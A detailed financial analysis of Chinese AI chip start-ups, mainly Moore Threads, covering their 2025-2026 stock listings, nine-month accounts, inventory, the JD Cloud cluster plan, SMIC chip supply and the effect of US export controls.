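Four of China's GPU and AI chip start-ups, often called the "four little dragons", went public within about nine months. Moore Threads was the first, listing on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies, on 5 December 2025. It raised 8 billion yuan by selling shares at 114.28 yuan each. The price rose 425 per cent on the first day, as 刘 reported in *上市首日开盘涨188%！燧原科技中一签浮盈超13万元* (2026). The company's market value soon passed 300 billion yuan.

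MetaX then listed on the same market on 17 December. It sold its shares at 104.66 yuan and raised 3.899 billion yuan after costs, according to 凤凰网's *沐曦股份前三季度扭亏赚6.39亿元，近六成来自金融资产收益* (2026). Its shares rose 693 per cent on the first day. Biren listed in Hong Kong on 2 January 2026, and another GPU designer, Iluvatar CoreX, did so later that month. Nikkei Asia reported that Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren were all putting the money they raised into chip research and development.

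Enflame, the fourth of the group, listed in Shanghai on 11 September 2026 and raised 6.119 billion yuan, mainly to develop its fifth and sixth generations of AI chips. Its shares opened 188 per cent above the issue price. Its prospectus shows how risky these businesses can be. Tencent, its largest shareholder, accounted for 83.79 per cent of its revenue in 2025, according to 虎嗅's *燧原科技CEO赵立东，最新表态* (2026). Enflame spent 1.135 billion yuan on research and development that year, more than its revenue of 990 million. It lost between 1.1 and 1.7 billion yuan in each of the three years to 2025, according to 第一财经's *中一签赚13万！燧原科技上市首日高开超188%* (2026).

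By then, investors had become more cautious about Moore Threads. On 7 September its shares fell by 20 per cent, the exchange's daily limit, after early investors became free to sell shares worth more than 10 billion yuan. The fall cut the company's market value by about 48.8 billion yuan. On 10 September the shares hit their lowest price since the listing and closed at 364.05 yuan, still more than three times the issue price. That valued Moore Threads at 171 billion yuan, less than MetaX (198 billion) and about a quarter of Cambricon's value (656 billion).

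Even at that low, Moore Threads was worth about 114 times its 2025 revenue. MetaX and Cambricon had similar multiples, of about 120 and 101. Enflame's was 171 when it listed, the highest among the listed AI chip start-ups, according to 财新's *AI芯片公司燧原上市开盘涨188% 市值约1700亿元* (2026). Investors were paying at least as much for each yuan of Moore Threads' sales as for Cambricon's, although Cambricon was already very profitable. That price makes sense only if Moore Threads' sales keep growing very quickly and it earns much more from them.

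### Accounts for January to September 2026

The figures for Moore Threads and Cambricon come from 郑's *摩尔线程第三季度扭亏，季度末存货超过前三季度营收* (2026), and those for MetaX come from 凤凰网. Biren's latest results, from 凤凰网's *壁仞科技发布2026年上半年财报* (2026), cover only the first half of the year. Huawei is not included because Ascend is one product line in a much larger company. One-off items are gains and losses from outside the main business, such as changes in the value of investments.

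| Company | Revenue (yuan) | Growth on a year earlier | Net profit (yuan) | Profit before one-off items (yuan) | Operating cash flow (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambricon | 9.526 billion | 107% | 3.715 billion | – | Third quarter only: −84 million |
| Moore Threads | 3.289 billion | 319% | 37.7 million | −131 million | −3.309 billion |
| MetaX | 2.824 billion | 128% | 639 million | 259 million | −1.338 billion |
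| Biren (January to June) | 1.236 billion | 1,998% | −377 million | −337 million (company's adjusted figure) | – |

Cambricon's net profit was 39% of its revenue, compared with about 1% for Moore Threads.

Moore Threads had slightly lower sales than MetaX in 2025 but higher sales in 2026. MetaX's main business is more profitable, however. In the third quarter, each company had revenue of about 1.5 billion yuan, but MetaX made a profit of 308 million yuan excluding one-off items, while Moore Threads made 20 million. Moore Threads spent 571 million yuan on research and development that quarter, 88 per cent more than a year earlier, partly to speed up work on its Huagang architecture.

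MetaX's net profit is less reliable than its operating result. Nearly 60 per cent of its nine-month profit came from one-off items, mainly its investments in other companies, which gained 926 million yuan in the first half and lost 383 million in the third quarter. Moore Threads' operating costs were slightly higher than its revenue over the nine months, and investment gains and other income made up the difference.

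Biren's net loss shrank from 1.601 billion yuan to 377 million, but much of the improvement was an accounting effect. Before the listing, investors could require Biren to buy back their shares, and Biren had to record changes in the value of that obligation as a cost. The investors' right ended when the shares began trading, as 杨 explained in *壁仞科技：上半年营收暴涨2107%* (2026). Biren's adjusted loss fell less, from 552 million yuan to 337 million.

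### Moore Threads' growth and its falling margin

Moore Threads' revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.552 billion yuan, 1,774 per cent more than a year earlier. The percentage is so high because the third quarter of 2025 was unusually weak, with revenue of only about 83 million yuan. The company had averaged about 350 million yuan a quarter in the first half of 2025 and took in about 720 million in the fourth quarter. Sales of large clusters can be this uneven because a few deliveries make up much of a quarter's revenue.

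The recent quarters are a better guide to growth. Revenue still grew very fast, roughly doubling in six months from about 740 million yuan in the first quarter of 2026 to 1 billion in the second and 1.55 billion in the third.

Moore Threads' gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, fell from 61.87 per cent in the first nine months of 2025 to 53.71 per cent a year later, according to 卜 (2026), in *摩尔线程Q3营收同比增长1773.9%，归母净利润4926万元扭亏为盈*. The weak third quarter of 2025, when the company made almost no gross profit, hides part of the fall. Comparing other periods gives a clearer picture:

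| Period | Gross margin |
|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | About 69% |
| First half of 2026 | 57% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | About 50% |

Moore Threads does not publish margins by product, so the reason its margin fell is uncertain. Its mix of products or customers may have changed, supply costs may have risen, or prices may have fallen, and several of these could apply at once. Large customers can bargain for discounts, memory has become more expensive, and a complete cluster may include bought-in equipment that earns less than the chips. Moore Threads still had a higher margin than Biren, whose gross profit was 43 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2026. But if the margin keeps falling, higher sales will do less to pay for research.

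### Inventory: secured supply or unsold goods?

Moore Threads reported a small profit while using up 3.309 billion yuan of cash, and three items explain almost all of the difference. Between the end of 2025 and the end of September 2026:

- Inventory rose by about 2.0 billion yuan, to 3.363 billion.
- Advance payments to suppliers rose by about 0.8 billion, to 2.599 billion.
- Unpaid customer bills rose by about 0.6 billion, to 994 million.

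Moore Threads had enough inventory for about 13 months of sales at its third-quarter pace, when the goods it sold cost it about 775 million yuan. The inventory is worth only slightly more than nine months of revenue because companies normally value inventory at cost, not at its selling price. Selling all of it at the third-quarter margin would bring in about 6.7 billion yuan in revenue.

Moore Threads says it built up stock deliberately to meet growing demand and protect its supply (苗, 2026, *科创板上市八个月后 摩尔线程筹划赴香港IPO*). This is plausible for a company on the Entity List, which may not be able to buy the same components next year. Cambricon has done the same, and its inventory of 11.665 billion yuan is even larger relative to its revenue. Moore Threads' inventory also fell slightly in the third quarter, from 3.55 billion yuan, while sales rose 55 per cent. The amount customers owe it has grown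 more slowly than its revenue, so there is little sign that it is increasing sales by letting them delay payment.

The less favourable explanation is that Moore Threads has bought or made more than it can sell at a good price. AI chips lose value quickly when better ones appear, and the company plans to replace the S5000 with a chip based on Huagang. If customers wait for the new chip, Moore Threads may have to cut the price of its older stock and record a loss. A falling margin would be an early sign, though it could have other causes.

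The evidence so far favours the company's explanation, mainly because its sales are rising and its competitors are stockpiling too. A breakdown of the inventory would help settle the question. A stock of memory and unfinished chips would suggest that the company has been securing supply, since these are hard to obtain and it may be able to use some of them in later products. A large stock of finished S5000 cards without buyers would be more worrying.

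### The planned Hong Kong listing

Moore Threads had 5.39 billion yuan of cash at the end of September 2026, 41 per cent less than at the start of the year. If its operations kept using cash at the same rate, that would last about 15 months. The company could slow the outflow by selling its inventory and buying less, but this would be risky when suppliers are short of capacity.

On 9 August 2026, Moore Threads announced plans to sell new shares in Hong Kong while keeping its Shanghai listing, citing international expansion, recruitment and better corporate governance. 财新's *摩尔线程拟赴港上市 上半年营收同比增长147%* (2026) gives a more practical reason, which is that the company needs capital because Chinese GPU makers are competing to secure production capacity and win internet companies as customers.

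When Moore Threads announced its plan to list H shares in Hong Kong, it had not decided how much to raise or when, and it still needed approval from shareholders and regulators. It said there was major uncertainty over whether the sale would go ahead, according to 钛媒体's *摩尔线程：筹划发行H股股票并在港交所主板上市*. The proposal allows 24 months from the shareholders' approval, so the listing could come as late as the second half of 2028. In June 2026, MetaX announced a similar plan to sell new shares equal to at most 5 per cent of its capital, and it may be seeking money from the same investors.

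## Data-centre orders and chip supply: what contracts and production estimates show

The largest order Moore Threads has documented is for 20,000 GPUs, and it had delivered all of them by December 2026. JD Cloud's planned cluster, five times that size, is not yet a firm order. Even firm orders don't guarantee sales, because China's foundries make too few advanced chips to supply every designer, and Huawei gets the largest share.

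### State buyers and internet companies

State-led computing centres, telecom operators and state-owned firms buy Chinese chips partly to comply with *xinchuang*, a policy of replacing foreign technology in government and state industry. According to 虎嗅's *国产GPU的“信创替补”时代结束了* (2026), these buyers adopt domestic chips sooner than internet companies do, which gives a new designer early income. But they buy project by project, often want customised systems and pay slowly. Enflame told the regulators reviewing its listing that customers outside the internet industry placed scattered orders and seldom reordered.

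Internet companies spend more and buy repeatedly, since they need more chips whenever their models or audiences grow. They spent 200.55 billion yuan on accelerator cards in 2025, about 53 per cent of China's total, according to consultancy figures that 虎嗅 cites. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, set aside about 85 billion yuan for AI chips in 2026, which is 21 times Moore Threads' revenue in the year to September.

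They are also harder to win. A person close to Enflame described three rounds of tests to 虎嗅:

1. The customer tests the hardware in its servers.
2. It checks that its own models run properly on the chips.
3. It gives a cluster a limited share of real work before relying on it fully.

The brokerage Huatai Securities breaks the process into six steps: sample cards, performance tests, a purchasing review, product introduction, a small order and finally volume purchases. Together they can take two years or more. Moore Threads released a new architecture every year from 2021 to 2024, so a chip that enters testing may have a successor before the large orders arrive.

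### Chinese rules that favour domestic chips

A state "secure and reliable" assessment guides official procurement. China has added domestic AI chips to the approved list for the first time, according to Tom's Hardware. Moore Threads said in its half-year report that its S5000 had passed the assessment and that computing centres in Beijing, Wuxi and Hangzhou had installed it, as 凤凰网 reported in August 2026.

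In its five-year plan for information and communications, the industry ministry calls for clusters of 10,000 and 100,000 cards or more, and for more work to make software run on Chinese chips. It sets a target of 9,800 exaflops of AI computing capacity by 2030, according to 凤凰网. If the target refers to 16-bit calculations, it equals the capacity of nearly 20 million S5000s, though it includes capacity China already has. Tom's Hardware has reported a draft plan for a $295 billion national network of data centres in which 80 per cent of the chips would be Chinese.

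These measures affect state buyers most directly. Private companies have more freedom to choose, but the government encourages them to buy Chinese products too, and they cannot count on a steady supply from Nvidia.

### The JD Cloud plan

JD Cloud, the cloud arm of the online retailer JD.com, announced plans on 9 September 2026 for a cluster of 100,000 Moore Threads GPUs. The cluster would train and run large models, support robotics and offer computing capacity to other companies, according to TechNode's *JD Cloud plans 100,000-GPU computing cluster powered by Moore Threads* (2026). JD Cloud described it as the first core cluster of this size to use Chinese GPUs at a major Chinese AI cloud provider.

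The press release, published by 第一财经 as *拥抱国产，京东云拟建设摩尔线程十万卡GPU智算集群* (2026), says JD Cloud "intends to" (拟) build a 100,000-card cluster of Moore Threads GPUs. A fuller account in 东方财富网's *筹谋十万卡国产算力！京东云拟采购摩尔线程GPU* (2026) covers joint work on chips, cloud software and model training, but gives no contract value, source of funds or delivery date. Seven weeks later, a sponsored article on Moore Threads' third-quarter results, 每日经济新闻's *单季营收同比增长逾17倍、提前扭亏为盈！摩尔线程三季报迎来兑现时刻* (2026), still said JD Cloud intended to build the cluster.

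| | JD Cloud cluster | Cluster announced in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 100,000 GPUs | 20,000 GPUs |
| Customer | JD Cloud | Not named |
| Chip | Not named | MTT S5000 |
| Orders | None announced | Placed through server makers and distributors |
| Price | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Schedule | Not disclosed | Delivery complete |
| Status | Planned | Installed and switched on |

The plan builds on a working relationship between JD Cloud and Moore Threads. In July 2026 JD Cloud's president, Cao Peng, said the two companies were developing JD's JoyAI models together and building a platform for running models. *拥抱国产智算，京东云拟采购摩尔线程十万卡GPU集群*, an investor's blog post on 东方财富网, adds that JD Cloud had already built a 10,000-card cluster with Moore Threads and other partners. The post is a weak source and doesn't specify how many of the cards came from Moore Threads.

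The full project of 100,000 cards would be very large for Moore Threads. If each card sells for 50% to 100% of Cambricon's average revenue per accelerator, the project would bring in 3 to 6 billion yuan, compared with Moore Threads' total revenue of 4.01 billion yuan in the year to September 2026. At those prices, it would take up 10 to 21 months of the company's output at the pace of early 2026.

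Moore Threads told investors in September that it was still developing the networking, software and scheduling systems for a cluster of 100,000 cards. In April it had linked this work to its next architecture, Huagang, according to 环球网. JD Cloud may therefore be planning to use a chip that Moore Threads has yet to sell. If so, the timetable depends on when Moore Threads can put that chip into production.

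### What Moore Threads has sold

The evidence for the 20,000-GPU cluster is stronger, because the company disclosed it in a stock exchange filing for which its directors are legally responsible. According to 摩尔线程's *关于面向大模型训练的20,000卡全功能GPU产品交付及智算集群点亮进展的自愿性披露公告* (2026), the customer's cumulative orders reached 20,000 GPUs and Moore Threads had delivered them all. The customer then told the company that the whole cluster was installed and switched on. The company warns that further orders are uncertain. The filing gives no training results, so it is evidence of sale and delivery but not yet of performance at that scale.

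Moore Threads had earlier won a 660-million-yuan order for one of its KUAE clusters, announced on 30 March 2026 (de la Maza, 2026, *Moore Threads Lands $91M AI Cluster Deal*). The order was worth 38 per cent of the company's revenue in the first half of the year. Revenue from cluster orders includes payment for equipment that Moore Threads buys from others, including processors, storage and network switches. According to 虎嗅, these purchases are a direct cause of the company's falling gross margin. In the 20,000-GPU project, by contrast, the company mainly supplied the GPUs.

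Moore Threads depends on very few customers for its sales. The five largest accounted for 91.36 per cent of sales in 2025, according to 虎嗅. In the first half of that year, one customer, which the company calls "R", provided 56.63 per cent of revenue. Data-centre products brought in 97.5 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2026 (张, 2026, *利好！国产GPU龙头摩尔线程，20000卡全功能GPU产品交付，将主要用于大模型训练*), so consumer graphics cards do little to spread the risk.

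Moore Threads says it took on leading internet companies and telecom operators as customers in the first half of 2026, but it has not named them. Its verb, 导入 ("introduce"), is also Huatai's name for the fourth of its six steps, which comes before even a small order. Moore Threads has separately said that it sold training and inference products to internet companies, so some have at least begun to buy. In August, 虎嗅 (Huxiu) still saw the lack of a customer on ByteDance's scale as the main gap in Moore Threads' business. JD Cloud could fill part of that gap if its plan becomes an order.

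### Rivals' orders

Cambricon is further ahead with internet companies. It is a core supplier to ByteDance, which first used its chips for inference and now also uses them for training, according to 虎嗅. Huawei is ByteDance's other main Chinese supplier.

Reuters has reported that ByteDance was in talks to buy at least 50,000 chips from Iluvatar CoreX, mainly to run its Doubao chatbot and other consumer products. Iluvatar shipped about 49,000 accelerators in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, so this one contract could match that year's shipments. A large customer can quickly build up a small chip designer, as Tencent did with Enflame. Tencent's purchases from Enflame rose from 100 million yuan in 2023 to 273 million in 2024 and 830 million in 2025, but they also left Enflame dependent on Tencent, a shareholder,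 for most of its revenue.

虎嗅 judged that MetaX and Biren had made less progress than the other start-ups. That may be too harsh on MetaX, which attributed its growth in 2025 to large repeat purchases (Tao, 2026, *Chinese GPU industry*). Designers usually struggle to get repeat business from state projects.

### How many AI chips can China make?

SMIC is in practice the only Chinese foundry that mass-produces AI chips with a 7-nanometre process, according to 虎嗅. It can process fewer than 20,000 wafers (silicon discs that each hold many chips) a month at this level, compared with more than 150,000 at TSMC. Phone and base-station processors need the same production lines.

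虎嗅 estimates that China could make about 2.6 million AI chips a year on the capacity planned for the end of 2026, against demand for 4.2 million. It gives Huawei about 43 per cent of the capacity and Cambricon 9 to 11 per cent. Its explanation of the total doesn't work, however. It assumes 500 to 600 chips per wafer, which implies a very small chip:

- Area of a 300-millimetre wafer: π × 150² = about 70,700 square millimetres
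- Area per chip: 70,700 ÷ 550 = about 130 square millimetres

That is the size of a phone processor, whereas Nvidia's A100 measures 826 square millimetres. The estimate also assumes that SMIC reaches its target of 70,000 wafers a month, three and a half times its current capacity. At 500 chips a wafer, that would yield 420 million chips a year. Even if half of them failed, 2.6 million AI chips would be just over 1 per cent of the working chips.

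A more realistic accelerator of 600 square millimetres would fit about 90 times on a wafer. The number of wafers needed then depends mostly on yield, the proportion of chips that work:

| Yield | Working chips per wafer | Wafers a month for 2.6 million chips a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 | About 4,800 |
| 20% | 18 | About 12,000 |
| 4% | 3.6 | About 60,000 |

SMIC's yield had only just passed 50 per cent in 2025, according to 虎嗅. If that figure is for phone-sized chips and defects occur at random, a chip 4.6 times as large would have a yield of 0.5 to the power of 4.6, or about 4 per cent. The real figure is probably much higher because designers can make many flawed chips usable by switching off the damaged parts. Accelerators that combine two large chips need twice as many wafers as those with one.

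The total of 2.6 million is nevertheless plausible, because shipments were similar. IDC counted 1.33 million accelerators shipped in the first half of 2026, excluding Nvidia's. Excluding AMD's as well would leave perhaps 1.25 million, or about 2.5 million a year, if AMD kept to its 2025 pace. TrendForce expected Chinese companies' shipments of high-end AI chips to grow by more than 83 per cent in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The same growth across all Chinese accelerators would raise shipments from 1.64 million in 2025 to about 3 million, although TrendForce's forecast covers only high-end chips. Shipments are an imperfect check on production, since some companies may have sold chips from stock or had them made abroad.

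The company shares are less reliable. Huawei's 43 per cent of 2.6 million chips would be 1.12 million, almost exactly its annual pace in IDC's count. But 虎嗅 says the 43 per cent includes Huawei's phone and base-station chips, while the 2.6 million excludes such products, so the match is partly coincidence. Cambricon's share would be 234,000 to 286,000 chips, somewhat above its pace of about 200,000 accelerators a year.

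### Where Moore Threads gets its chips and memory

SMIC is the most likely manufacturer of the S5000, since TSMC cannot supply Moore Threads without a US licence. Huxiu (虎嗅) lists the company among more than ten designers competing for the SMIC capacity left over by Huawei and Cambricon. This evidence is indirect and does not show how many wafers Moore Threads receives.

Accounts differ on the order in which chip designers get advanced capacity. Tao reported in March 2026 that the authorities were said to coordinate it centrally, with Huawei first, followed by Cambricon, T-Head, Sugon, Moore Threads and MetaX. People in the industry told 虎嗅 that Huawei, T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin had priority. In both accounts Moore Threads comes after companies in large technology groups. An order from JD Cloud might help Moore Threads get capacity as well as increase its sales, if the authorities or SMIC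 favour designers with a big customer.

Moore Threads' advance payments to suppliers almost doubled in the third quarter of 2026, which suggests that it expects to sell more and that suppliers can demand money early.

High-bandwidth memory, which is also under US export controls, may be as scarce as chipmaking capacity. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the US make most of the world's supply. Huawei's Ascend 950DT falls much further short of the company's roadmap in memory than in computing speed, as one would expect if memory were the scarcer part. The memory in Moore Threads' S5000 is typical of an older generation, similar to the A100's. The memory's supplier is not publicly known, so it is unclear whether Moore Threads relies on stock from before the controls or has a source it can expand.

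### Do US controls help or hold back Chinese chipmakers?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that the controls hand the Chinese market to local competitors. In May 2026 he put Nvidia's share of it at "zero", according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia officially shipped no new accelerators to Chinese customers in the first half of the year, though IDC still counted 678,000 of its products, and some reach China through unofficial channels. Huang has an interest in looser rules, but forecasters also expect a large shift to local suppliers. In June, TrendForce predicted that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market would fall from 34 per cent in 2025 to 21 per cent in 2026 (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*). By August it expected Chinese companies to take 90 per cent of the accelerator market.

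After BIS restricted remote access to advanced chips in November, Nvidia suspended shipments of the affected servers to four South-East Asian countries, according to 凤凰网. Kaiyuan Securities, a Chinese brokerage, expects this to push Chinese customers who rent computing power abroad towards domestic chips. Brokerages earn money when investors trade shares, so they have a reason to be optimistic, but the argument about demand is sound. Demand also comes from China's own procurement rules, which would favour Moore Threads even if Nvidia could sell freely.

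The supply record strongly supports the opposing argument, that the controls limit what Chinese companies can make by denying them TSMC's factories, advanced chipmaking machines and foreign memory. The market did not grow in units in the first half of 2026, even though ByteDance and others were raising their budgets. The estimated gap between production and demand was 1.6 million units, close to the annual pace of about 1.5 million that Nvidia and AMD were still supplying. Chinese chipmakers would struggle to fill the gap if those imports stopped.

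Moore Threads earned only 1.9 million yuan outside China in 2025 and nothing in the first half of 2026, according to 虎嗅, while Tom's Hardware has reported that Huawei plans to sell Ascend clusters in South Korea. Export controls have improved Moore Threads' chances with customers at home but left it competing with Huawei for capacity at SMIC. If that capacity gets near 70,000 wafers a month, Moore Threads could turn much more of the domestic demand into sales. If it stays closer to 20,000, Moore Threads would have to compete with every other Chinese accelerator maker for the wafers to fill a firm order from JD Cloud.
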